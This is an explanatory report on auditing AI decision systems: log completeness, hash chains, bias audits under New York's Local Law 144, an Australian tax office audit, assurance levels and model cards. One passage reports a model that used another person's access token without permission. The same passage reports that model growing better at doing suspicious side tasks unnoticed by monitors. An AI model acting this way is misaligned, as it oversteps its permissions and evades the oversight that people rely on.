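The auditor has to start from the payments because the log doesn't show which payments are missing from it. If the agency examined only its 9,900 log entries, it would find that 81% were complete but wouldn't know that another 100 payments existed. The payment records are a useful comparison because separate checks help keep them accurate. Claimants complain when money doesn't arrive, and the agency has to reconcile its accounts with the bank.

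The auditor has to match each payment to its own log entry, using a claim number that both systems share, because equal totals can hide missing entries. If the log contained 100 duplicates, the agency would have 10,000 entries for 10,000 payments and still have no record of the decisions behind 100 of them. Matching each log entry to a payment finds a different fault, such as approvals that never led to a payment.

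Payment records also leave out refusals. The cleaner received no money in March, so if her refusal were missing from the log, this test would not detect it. To find missing refusals, the auditor needs another independent list, such as one of all applications the agency received, and should check that each application ended in a payment, a refusal letter or a place in the queue.

Missing log entries are unlikely to be random. A server failure may erase one afternoon's records, or staff may process urgent claims outside the usual software. Mistakes also seem more likely at those times, so if 1% of entries are missing, they could include far more than 1% of the errors.

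Small samples can miss such a gap. If 100 of the 10,000 payments have no entry, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a one in twenty chance of finding nothing wrong. Matching claim numbers by computer takes little work, so the agency should check every payment for an entry. Its auditors can then concentrate on a sample of the 8,000 complete entries, because a completed field can still be wrong or useless. If 400 of the entries gave "OK" as the reason for an override, an auditor could reasonably count only 7,600 decisions as reconstructable.

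### What a chain of digital fingerprints can't detect

Vendors often promote logs that nobody can secretly alter. The usual method relies on digital fingerprints, or hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from a piece of data. Even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different code. In a chained log, the software calculates each new fingerprint from the new entry together with the previous fingerprint:

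new fingerprint = hash(new entry + previous fingerprint)

Suppose the log contains three entries, for the cleaner's claim and the two claims after it. If a manager later changes "approved" to "rejected" in the first entry, its contents no longer produce the fingerprint stored with it. If the manager also replaces that fingerprint, the second entry no longer matches, and replacing the second entry's fingerprint causes the same mismatch in the third. Removing the second entry would also be detectable, because the third entry depends on the second's fingerprint.

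Someone who controls the whole log could still hide a change by recalculating every fingerprint after the altered entry. The agency can guard against this by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside body each night. A forged chain would then end in a different fingerprint from the one the outside body holds. The outside copy would also reveal that someone had cut entries from the end of the log.

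The fingerprints can't show that an event is missing if the software never recorded it. Suppose the logging server fails just after recording the cleaner's claim, and the agency makes 100 payments before it recovers. The next entry links directly to the cleaner's, every fingerprint matches, and the chain of 9,900 entries passes the test. A false entry written at the time of the decision will also pass, because the test only detects changes made afterward.

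*Traccia* (2026), a platform for recording what AI systems do, attaches fingerprints to inputs and outputs and links each automated decision to the reviewer's identity, decision and comments. This is more than many of the checklists call for. But the paper says the process turns raw data into compliance evidence "without any gap", and fingerprints can't support that claim. To check it, an organisation would have to compare the platform's records with a source outside the platform.

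The agency could prevent most gaps by having the payment system block any payment without a log entry number. But a logging failure would then stop people's benefits. An emergency route for urgent payments would avoid that, provided staff keep a separate list of these payments and add the missing records later.

### Agents, summaries and reruns

A decision is harder to reconstruct when it involves many steps. Suppose the agency replaces its tool with an AI agent that looks up tax records, emails employers, calculates income and drafts the letter, taking 40 steps for each claim. If each step has a 99.5% chance of leaving a complete record, and the gaps are unrelated, only about 82% of claims (0.995⁴⁰) will have a complete record of every step.

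Even a complete sequence may not answer a claimant's questions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found that agents' records often help developers reproduce a fault but don't help people who need someone to answer for a decision. Several systems in the study produced detailed technical records but no equivalent for the person whose account or transaction had changed. A log may show that an agent sent a message, but not who authorised the recipient or which policy allowed it. At the agency, an investigator could see that the agent had emailed the cleaner's employer, but not whether the cleaner had agreed to this.

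The AI Act offers little help in locating the faulty step. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* interprets the Act to mean that a model and the services it calls count as a single AI system, and that a regulator's finding of non-compliance applies to the whole system. The agency would have to choose to record which component supplied each figure.

The records must also be readable. Errors are easy to miss in a long list of an agent's steps, but a summary can hide them too, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) recounts that an interface Grunde-McLaughlin's team designed to help people find errors raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy. The paper also cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking rather than full review. An investigator has more time than a developer in the middle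 of a task, but will be tempted to start with the agent's own summary. If the agent misread a payslip, its summary will probably repeat the wrong income, so the investigator should check the summary against records that the surrounding software produced, such as the tax data the agent received.

The agency has to store the model's output, because running the model again may not reproduce it. Generative models often choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs, and the vendor may have withdrawn the old version by the time someone complains. If an investigator ran the cleaner's claim 20 times on the original version and got 14 refusals and six grants, that would be evidence that the tool is unstable, but it wouldn't establish which recommendation the caseworker saw on 3 March. *ComplianceAtlas* treats a log as deficient if its link to the model version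 doesn't allow someone to reproduce the result. For generative models, exact reproduction may be impossible even with a perfect log, so a stored output is a more realistic requirement.

### Six months may be too short, and forever is too long

An organisation that deletes its logs after six months meets the AI Act's minimum, but may lose them before anyone asks about a decision. If the agency's auditors begin their annual review in January, they will find nothing from before July. Mistakes can also take months to discover. The cleaner appealed in time, but someone who learned in October of a similar error in a March decision would find the record gone. Since the Act requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, an agency whose claimants have a year to appeal has good reason to keep its decision records for at least that long.

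Under the GDPR, organisations can keep personal data only for as long as they need it for a legitimate purpose, so they can't keep every log indefinitely. A benefits log contains people's incomes, illnesses and family circumstances, and it also shows how quickly each caseworker works. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that rich logs can expose workers' actions and private records to developers or auditors who don't need them. It recommends rules on purpose, access and retention, along with a way to extract only the evidence needed for a dispute.

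The agency could keep full logs, including caseworkers' clicks, for six months, and then keep only the eight parts of the decision record until the deadline for appeals passes. It could replace caseworkers' names with codes and give the key to someone outside their line of management. An appeal officer would see one claim, and an auditor would see a sample. Chained fingerprints complicate deletion, because removing an entry looks like tampering. The agency could avoid this by putting only the fingerprints in the chain and storing the personal data elsewhere. It could then delete the data on schedule and leave the chain intact, but nobody could check afterwards what the deleted entry contained.

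Removing sensitive details earlier creates a similar problem. *Traccia* removes or replaces them before it stores a record. If it removed the amounts from the cleaner's payslips, an investigator couldn't tell from the log that the tool had counted €600 twice. The agency could instead keep the payslips in its claims system and log a reference to them, with a fingerprint to confirm later that nobody had swapped them. It would then have to align the two systems' deletion dates. If the claims system erased the payslips after three months and the log lasted a year, the log entry would still count as complete even though the payslips it pointed to no longer existed.

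## Do outside audits find what organisations miss?

Outside auditors have found serious gaps that organisations had missed or left unfixed, mostly in monitoring, record-keeping and enforcement. They have rarely tested whether human reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes, so a clean report may only mean that the auditors didn't check this.

### Four ways to miss a problem

An outside auditor could find nothing wrong at the benefits agency and still miss problems. The agency might have left a second tool, which one regional office uses to flag suspected fraud, off its list of AI systems. The auditor might have sampled decisions from January to June and missed a breakdown in September. The agency might have handed over its policies but not its case files. Or the auditor might have confirmed that the tool is right 98% of the time without checking what caseworkers do when it is wrong.

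A complete audit identifies all the relevant systems, covers the whole period, gives the auditor access to non-public evidence, and tests the people as well as the model. Even identifying all the systems can be difficult for a large organisation. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), New York City still has no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools and relies on the agencies to report what they use. An auditor can't draw a fair sample from a list with an unknown number of gaps. Purchase records and software licences might reveal missing tools.

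### What New York's bias audit measures

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is the best-studied law requiring outside audits of AI. Since July 2023, employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city have needed a bias audit from an independent auditor every year. They must publish a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates, at least ten business days in advance, which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

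The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and compares each group with the one it selects most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. US regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, according to the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on an audit's results.

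The audit also covers only the tool's output. Suppose recruiters then hire 25 of the 50 men and 10 of the 40 women whom the tool advanced. Overall, 25% of the men and 10% of the women get jobs, a ratio of 0.4, but the published ratio would still be 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if the recruiters had corrected the imbalance. A Local Law 144 audit therefore provides no evidence of whether human review works.

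However, an employer can avoid the audit altogether by using human review. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equal factors does not have to commission an audit, and no auditor checks whether the recruiters work that way. Adding a reviewer doesn't exempt a tool from the EU's AI Act in this way.

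### Missing applicants and invented data

Gerchick and colleagues collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in all. Of these, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so the audits do find possible problems. But many of the ratios are based on incomplete data, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

Suppose another 20 people in the earlier example applied without stating their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have selected 40 of 120 women, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If it selected all 20, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely because it requires all the applicants with missing data to be in one group. When the researchers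 assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women at another. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.6 for the less successful group, but the pooled data show 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women selected, a ratio of 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that the city's own worked example appears to merge data like this, across both employers and jobs.

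If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use "test data" instead, and 16% of the audit reports did. In some cases, auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will be roughly equal across groups, regardless of how the real tool treats those groups.

Some of this variation was predictable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how they access the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it.

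### One violation or seventeen?

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published an audit of how well the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

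Both teams looked at the same companies, so chance in choosing the sample can't explain the gap. DLA Piper reports that the department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but didn't use it, and didn't consult the city's technology office when deciding on possible violations. Nobody has fully investigated the 17 potential violations, and one company can account for several, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

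The city had taken the 32 names from published lists of companies known to have posted bias audits. The review therefore left out every employer that had posted none, and those employers probably had the most serious violations.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports 12 test calls, of which three got through. With so few calls, the true share that fail to reach the department could be from about 47% to 91%, but even 47% would be a poor result for a system that depends on complaints.

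A better helpline would solve only part of the problem, because a rejected candidate may never learn that a tool was involved. Cunningham and Witt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that non-compliance often comes to light only through structured reviews.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and more use of technical experts. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance, because the department's main source of evidence was a helpline that misdirected most of the test calls.

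(Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, gives a similar account of the findings.)

The Comptroller tested the city's enforcement, not the recruiters who use the tools. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees, which might provide some of the evidence on outcomes that the bias audits lack.

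### Only 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit

An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), included employers not known to have published anything. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

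This looks like mass disobedience, but the study's title refers to the reason it doesn't prove that. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing was supposed to post anything. The researchers list seven possible explanations:

- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It uses one but hasn't heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for the results.
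- It has had an audit and is withholding it to reduce its legal risk.
- It notifies candidates by email or post.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

The first explanation involves no violation, and the fifth clearly does. The sixth would explain a missing notice but not a missing audit. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't have seen notices that employers send only to applicants.

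Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted the audit the law requires. The compliance rate could be anywhere from about 5%, if all 391 used tools covered by the law, to 100%, if only those 18 did. The researchers couldn't narrow this range because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said it didn't.

In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then chose not to publish it. A company with a bad impact ratio may prefer paying the city's penalty, at most $1,500 per violation per day, to giving rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. The published audits are therefore probably more favourable than the unpublished ones. A public register of all the tools in use, with an audit filed for each, would show which audits are missing.

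### Fourteen models at the Australian tax office

National audit offices can demand internal records that students cannot find by searching websites. The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (February 2025) reported that the tax office had 43 AI models of its own in use in May 2024. The auditors examined in detail all 14 that it had deployed since July 2023.

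Managers on the business side had approved all 14 models for use, but the auditors found no evidence that the staff who would work with the models had tested any of them first, or that anyone was monitoring any model's performance over time. The tax office had prepared training materials for users of only one model, and said the users of ten others already knew enough not to need training. Of all the models in use, 74% lacked the data ethics assessment that the tax office's own framework called for.

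The auditors examined every model from that period, so sampling error doesn't affect their findings about those 14. But the 14 aren't a random sample of all 43, and older models might be in better or worse shape. All 14 had been running for less than a year, which partly excuses the lack of long-term evaluation but not the lack of monitoring.

The auditors also looked at models that select tax returns with suspicious work expenses for an officer to review. For two of these models, officers adjusted at least one claim in 97.86% and 99.60% of completed cases. Like high approval rates, these figures might reflect good models or officers who go along with whatever a model flags. They also can't show how many bad claims the models missed. The tax office's regular reports didn't compare the results with those from before the models existed.

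The tax office's internal auditors had already raised some of these problems. In March 2022, they reported that they had identified gaps in AI governance and given advice on them, but the tax office couldn't find that advice when the outside auditors asked for it. An outside audit can therefore be useful even when it repeats what insiders know, because a report to parliament is much less likely to be lost. The tax office accepted all seven recommendations and planned to have a model register and performance monitoring fully in place by December 2026.

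The audit office didn't measure how often tax officers catch a model's mistakes. Its head, Caralee McLiesh, wrote that the office was still building its ability to test in more depth how AI tools work in practice.

### What can 25 clean files prove?

When there are too many decisions to examine, auditors take a sample. Suppose an auditor picks 25 of the benefits agency's 10,000 monthly reviews at random and finds that caseworkers carried out all 25 properly. The failure rate could still be well above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with this result, the auditor works out how common failures would have to be for a clean sample to have only a 5% chance:

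(1 − failure rate)²⁵ = 0.05, so failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11%

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 11% of reviews were faulty. In a month with 10,000 reviews, more than 1,100 could be faulty. Larger samples give better assurance, but the number of files needed rises quickly.

| Random files checked, no failures found | Highest plausible failure rate | Faulty reviews that could remain among 10,000 |
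| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 11.3% | about 1,130 |
| 60 | 4.9% | about 490 |
| 150 | 2.0% | about 200 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |

The calculation works only if every file had the same chance of being selected. If a manager chose the 25 files, or they all came from one quiet week, the auditor has learned little about the other files.

A random sample of this size is also a poor test of whether caseworkers notice errors. The tool is wrong in one file out of 50, so there is a 60% chance that 25 random files contain none of its mistakes. An auditor could review all 25 and agree with every decision without ever seeing how a caseworker handles a wrong recommendation. Planting errors solves this problem, especially if the outside auditor, rather than the agency, chooses them.

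### Four levels of assurance

An audit report is easier to use if it states how much confidence the auditor's access and time justify. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. The costs in the table are their rough estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Approximate cost | What the auditor could still miss |
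| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; can query the system and see a little internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, decision records and staff | $1 million or more | Problems in systems or processes outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
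| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; adds hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they published the proposal in January 2026, level 3 looked very difficult and level 4 was infeasible.

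The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for human oversight. At level 1, the auditor largely relies on the company's own account of how it makes decisions. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, reads its records and interviews staff to check whether they follow the policy. An auditor could confirm, for example, that managers completed the required safety checks before releasing a model. But the methods listed for the four levels don't include planting errors to see whether human reviewers catch them. A company could therefore earn a high level of assurance without anyone measuring how many errors its reviewers catch, unless the auditor decided to add that test.

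An audit's conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the system. Brundage and colleagues therefore also propose that each audit state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and expire when those conditions change. Most of the published New York audits would probably not meet this standard. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed substantially between its 2023 and 2024 audits, because the reports gave no version number.

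### Cost, secrecy and the auditor's fee

A leading AI company may be able to afford the estimated prices, but a small vendor or a local benefits office may not. Brundage and colleagues accept that cheaper audits make sense where a mistaken conclusion would do less harm. The benefits office also has less to examine, because its auditor needs to test its caseworkers and its tool's recommendations, which doesn't require years of access to a developer's computers.

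Confidentiality is a harder problem to solve. A thorough auditor of an AI company may see trade secrets, security weaknesses and the model itself, all of which a thief would value. The proposal includes safeguards used in other industries, such as work on company premises, monitored laptops and penalties for leaks. Some software lets an auditor run tests without seeing the underlying secrets, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The public would usually receive a summary or redacted report, and would have to trust that it fairly reflected the full report.

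That trust is harder to justify if the company chose and paid the auditor. Brundage and colleagues say that the fee should never depend on the result, but acknowledge that this isn't enough, since an auditor may still hope for more work from the same company. They suggest limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, waiting periods before staff move between auditor and company, and, at level 3, payment from someone other than the company. Some of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain business from the proposal, although the restrictions would also apply to those organisations.

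Some evidence suggests that outside auditors can be unreliable. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution which found that both firms and their third-party auditors had reported false data. Gerchick and colleagues describe a New York auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. This doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient, because employers whose tools failed may not have published the results.

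The New York Comptroller and the Australian audit office were much more critical, and the bodies they examined hadn't hired them. The comparison isn't a fair test of the effect of fees, because they also examined public bodies rather than private companies' software. But it suggests that the benefits agency could ask a public audit office to choose the auditor, approve the planted errors and publish the catch rate, whatever the result.

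## What can a model card show about oversight?

A deployer can learn from a model card where the model is likely to go wrong, and an auditor can use it to decide what to test. But developers usually write the card before release, so it can't show whether a deployer's reviewers notice the model's mistakes.

### From a short card to 200 pages

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers publish a short document with each trained model. It would cover the model's details, intended use, training data, test data, performance measures, results, ethical considerations and known limits. It would also list factors that might affect performance, such as a person's age or the lighting in a photograph. Developers would report results separately for different groups, because a good average can hide poor performance for one group.

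One of their sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A person checking the output would know to examine those labels more carefully. But the proposed headings don't cover how well people check the output, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it.

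Developers of general-purpose models now publish much longer documents, often called system cards, which also describe the safeguards around a model. OpenAI published one for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and another for GPT-4 in 2023. These models have no single intended use, so their developers test for misuse and dangerous abilities as well as accuracy.

*System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (Anthropic, February 2026) reports that the model was sometimes too quick to take risky actions without permission. In one internal case, the model couldn't log in to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. It found an access token that it knew belonged to someone else and used that instead of asking the user to log in. This gives companies good reason to remove stray credentials from their systems and to restrict actions that need them. Anthropic also reports that the model had become better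 at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting the attention of automated monitors, which is a reason not to rely on such monitors alone.

These warnings are useful, but a deployer can't work out from them how often a user would have noticed the borrowed token. Anthropic's 13.6% figure for how often people reject a dangerous command came six months later, from its separate experiment with paid testers.

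### Seven questions for the benefits agency

Suppose the benefits agency's vendor supplies an honest and detailed model card. An auditor who wants to know whether the caseworkers' oversight works might ask seven questions.

| Auditor's question | Can the card answer it? | What the agency would still need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How does the tool tend to fail? | Mostly | A record of failures that appear only in use |
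| On whom did the vendor test it? | Yes | A comparison with the agency's own claimants |
| Which version is this? | Partly | Logs showing which version handled each claim |
| How many files does each caseworker review? | No | Staffing and queue records |
| What share of errors do they catch? | No | Tests with planted errors |
| Do they intervene in time? | No | Timestamps for each step, compared with payment dates |
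| How often is the tool wrong here? | No, but it may help predict this | Fresh decisions on a random sample of claims |

The card covers the tool well but the agency poorly, and better writing wouldn't fix that. If the agency cut its caseworkers from ten to two, the remaining two would have far less time for each file, but the vendor's card would stay the same.

A vendor could include some evidence about reviewers. It might ask 40 experienced caseworkers to use the tool on old claims, with errors planted among them, and publish the share of those errors they caught. This would be useful because buyers would learn from a low rate that the tool's mistakes are hard to spot. But a high rate would show only that oversight can work with those caseworkers, that screen and that workload. Auditors would call this evidence of design effectiveness. The agency would still need to show operating effectiveness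 with its own staff.

A vendor could also update the card with results from its customers. That would solve part of the timing problem, although an average over 30 agencies could easily hide an agency where caseworkers approve everything.

### Why an honest error rate can be wrong locally

The tool's local error rate can differ from the one in the card even if the vendor tested it carefully. Suppose the tool is wrong on 1% of claims from employees and 11% of claims from self-employed people. If 10% of the claims in the vendor's test came from self-employed people, its overall error rate was:

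(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 11%) = 2%

At a second agency in a farming area, 30% of claims come from self-employed people:

(0.7 × 1%) + (0.3 × 11%) = 4%

With 10,000 recommendations a month, the second agency would have 400 errors instead of 200. If its caseworkers caught half of them, 200 would get through, as many as the first agency's tool makes in total.

The second agency can predict the 4% before it buys the tool only if the card breaks the results down by type of claimant, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, rather than giving just the average. That prediction assumes the tool will handle the agency's self-employed claimants as it did those in the test, and it could be wrong if local accountants lay out their documents differently or the benefit rules change after the vendor writes the card.

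The harm can also come from what an organisation does with a prediction. In a letter, the California Department of Justice (2026) describes an algorithm that the University of California San Francisco used to predict which patients would miss appointments. Staff could then double-book those patients' slots. Poorer and marginalised patients were double-booked more often than others. A model card could have accurately reported how well the algorithm predicted missed appointments without revealing this disparity, because the harm depended on the decision to double-book.

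The same letter describes a case where a card might have helped more. Hospitals and insurers across the US used a tool to find patients who needed extra care, and it underestimated the needs of Black patients. The tool treated high healthcare costs as a sign of medical need, but Black patients often had lower costs because they had less access to care. If a card had stated plainly that the tool predicted costs, an alert reader could have spotted the flaw before any hospital used it.

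### Using the card to design a test

The agency's auditor can use the card to choose which errors to plant. The card might report that 60% of the errors in the vendor's tests involved irregular earnings, 30% household membership and 10% missing documents. The auditor can then plant errors in those proportions, so that too many easy ones don't inflate the catch rate. The agency should replace the vendor's proportions with its own once it has rechecked enough claims to know them.

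The agency can also compare its own results with those on the card. If the vendor reported an error rate of 2% and the agency's experienced staff find 5%, then the claimants differ from those in the test, the tool has changed or the vendor's figure was wrong. The agency would need to investigate which, but without the card it might not have realised that anything needed explaining.

A card can also be out of date or untrue. The agency can check whether it is out of date by comparing the version number in the card with the one in its logs, but false claims are harder to detect. The California letter mentions a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI developer over false claims about its products. Any warning a vendor leaves out of the card will also be missing from the caseworkers' training and from an audit based on the card.

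### How much do developers publish?

Many cards have gaps in the parts a reviewer most needs. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least consistently. A deployer would therefore often not learn from the card how a model fails.

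The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that adding the cards was moderately associated with more downloads afterwards. This suggests that some people consider cards when choosing a model. It doesn't show that they chose better models or oversaw them more carefully.

The companies behind the best-known models vary widely in how much they disclose. The 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had changed the indicators and the set of companies, so the fall doesn't measure precisely how much less companies disclosed.

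AI agents have even less documentation, although they can do damage without a person acting on their advice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents. It found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23.

None of these studies tested whether the published information was true, and a company can test thoroughly without publishing the results. A high transparency score is not evidence about human review. A missing card is more informative, because a deployer that doesn't know how a tool fails can't easily tell its reviewers what to look for.

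### The EU's documentation form

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, July 2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. It includes a standard form for documenting general-purpose models, the kind that other companies build into their own products. Developers who sign the code agree to keep the form up to date. The form covers the model's design and release, licence, acceptable and intended uses, training process, data sources, and the computing power and energy involved.

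Unlike a public model card, the form marks each item for one or more of three readers: the EU's AI Office, national authorities and companies that build products on the model. The authorities have to request the items marked for them. The companies get what they need to understand the model's abilities and limits, but not the figures on computing power and energy, which are for the authorities only.

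The benefits agency is not one of those readers. If its vendor built the screening tool on a general-purpose model, the model's developer would inform the vendor, and the agency would depend on the vendor to pass on anything relevant. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the vendor will also have to supply instructions for use, which under Article 13 must cover the tool's accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures.

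These instructions should be more useful to a caseworker than the form or a typical model card, because they are about a particular tool and its users. But like any policy, they can't show whether caseworkers follow them.

### America's compulsory cards

US health software is a practical test of compulsory model cards. A federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic health records software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in an important Medicare programme. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having a certified system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

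ONC proposed the HTI-1 rule in 2023 and finalised it around the turn of the year. From January 2025, developers whose certified software offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 pieces of information about it available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule's fate, says these included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, its performance and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

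Unlike most model cards, the US cards were editable by some users. Certified software had to let a limited group of users write or revise the information, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association. A hospital could therefore have supplemented the developer's information with the error rate it measured among its own patients.

ONC expected the information to help hospitals choose more accurate tools. It estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years for sepsis alone. For those savings to occur, someone at the hospital had to read the card, understand it and pick a better tool as a result, and the better tool had to improve treatment.

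### Did anyone read them?

ONC came to doubt that people were using the cards. On 29 December 2025, less than a year after the cards came into use, it proposed removing them in a rule known as HTI-5. According to the proposal (Federal Register, 2025), developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC wrote that it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed any of the information, or that a card had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data.

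ONC gave other reasons too. It considered the requirement a burden on innovation and wanted to comply with a 2025 executive order on removing barriers to AI. Developers had complained that other technology companies could sell similar AI without meeting the same requirements, and ONC conceded that it lacked the authority to treat all the companies alike.

The lack of public evidence doesn't prove that nobody read the cards. Hospitals have little reason to publish how often their staff open an information screen, and the proposal contains no count. The reports about clinicians came from the developers who had to produce the cards and so had an interest in removing the rule. The cards also had little time to affect purchases, which a hospital may make only every few years.

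But ONC had a reasonable point about benefits. It had justified the requirement with a large estimate of the benefits, and could find no published research to support it. A doctor with a deteriorating patient also seems unlikely to stop and read about a tool's training data. The evidence that explanations don't reliably help reviewers catch errors is another reason to doubt that a card improves bedside decisions.

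However, the cards may be useful even if clinicians don't read them. Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters on the proposal argued that the real readers were the teams that buy, govern and monitor a hospital's software. Suppose the benefits agency's ten caseworkers never open the vendor's card during a month of 10,000 reviews, but the person who trains them read it once, learned that the tool sometimes counts a second payslip twice, and had a warning added to the screen for claimants with two jobs. A log of how often caseworkers opened the card would show no use, even though the card might have improved hundreds of reviews.

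### California's case for the cards

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opposed the proposal in a letter to the federal government in February 2026. His office had begun an inquiry into healthcare algorithms in August 2022. Many hospitals told his office they relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased. The hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built the models, and said vendors often treated important information as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from their data but reported no internal check on whether this affected bias.

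Bonta also cited a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. The survey received more than 150 responses, and about 90% of respondents rated transparency about AI as important. Bonta argued that if providers found the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them.

This is decent evidence that hospitals want more information, but not that they used the cards, since people can value information they never look at. The inquiry began more than two years before the cards became compulsory, and the letter doesn't say how many hospitals answered or when. The survey went to members of a group that promotes responsible AI, who were already likely to favour transparency.

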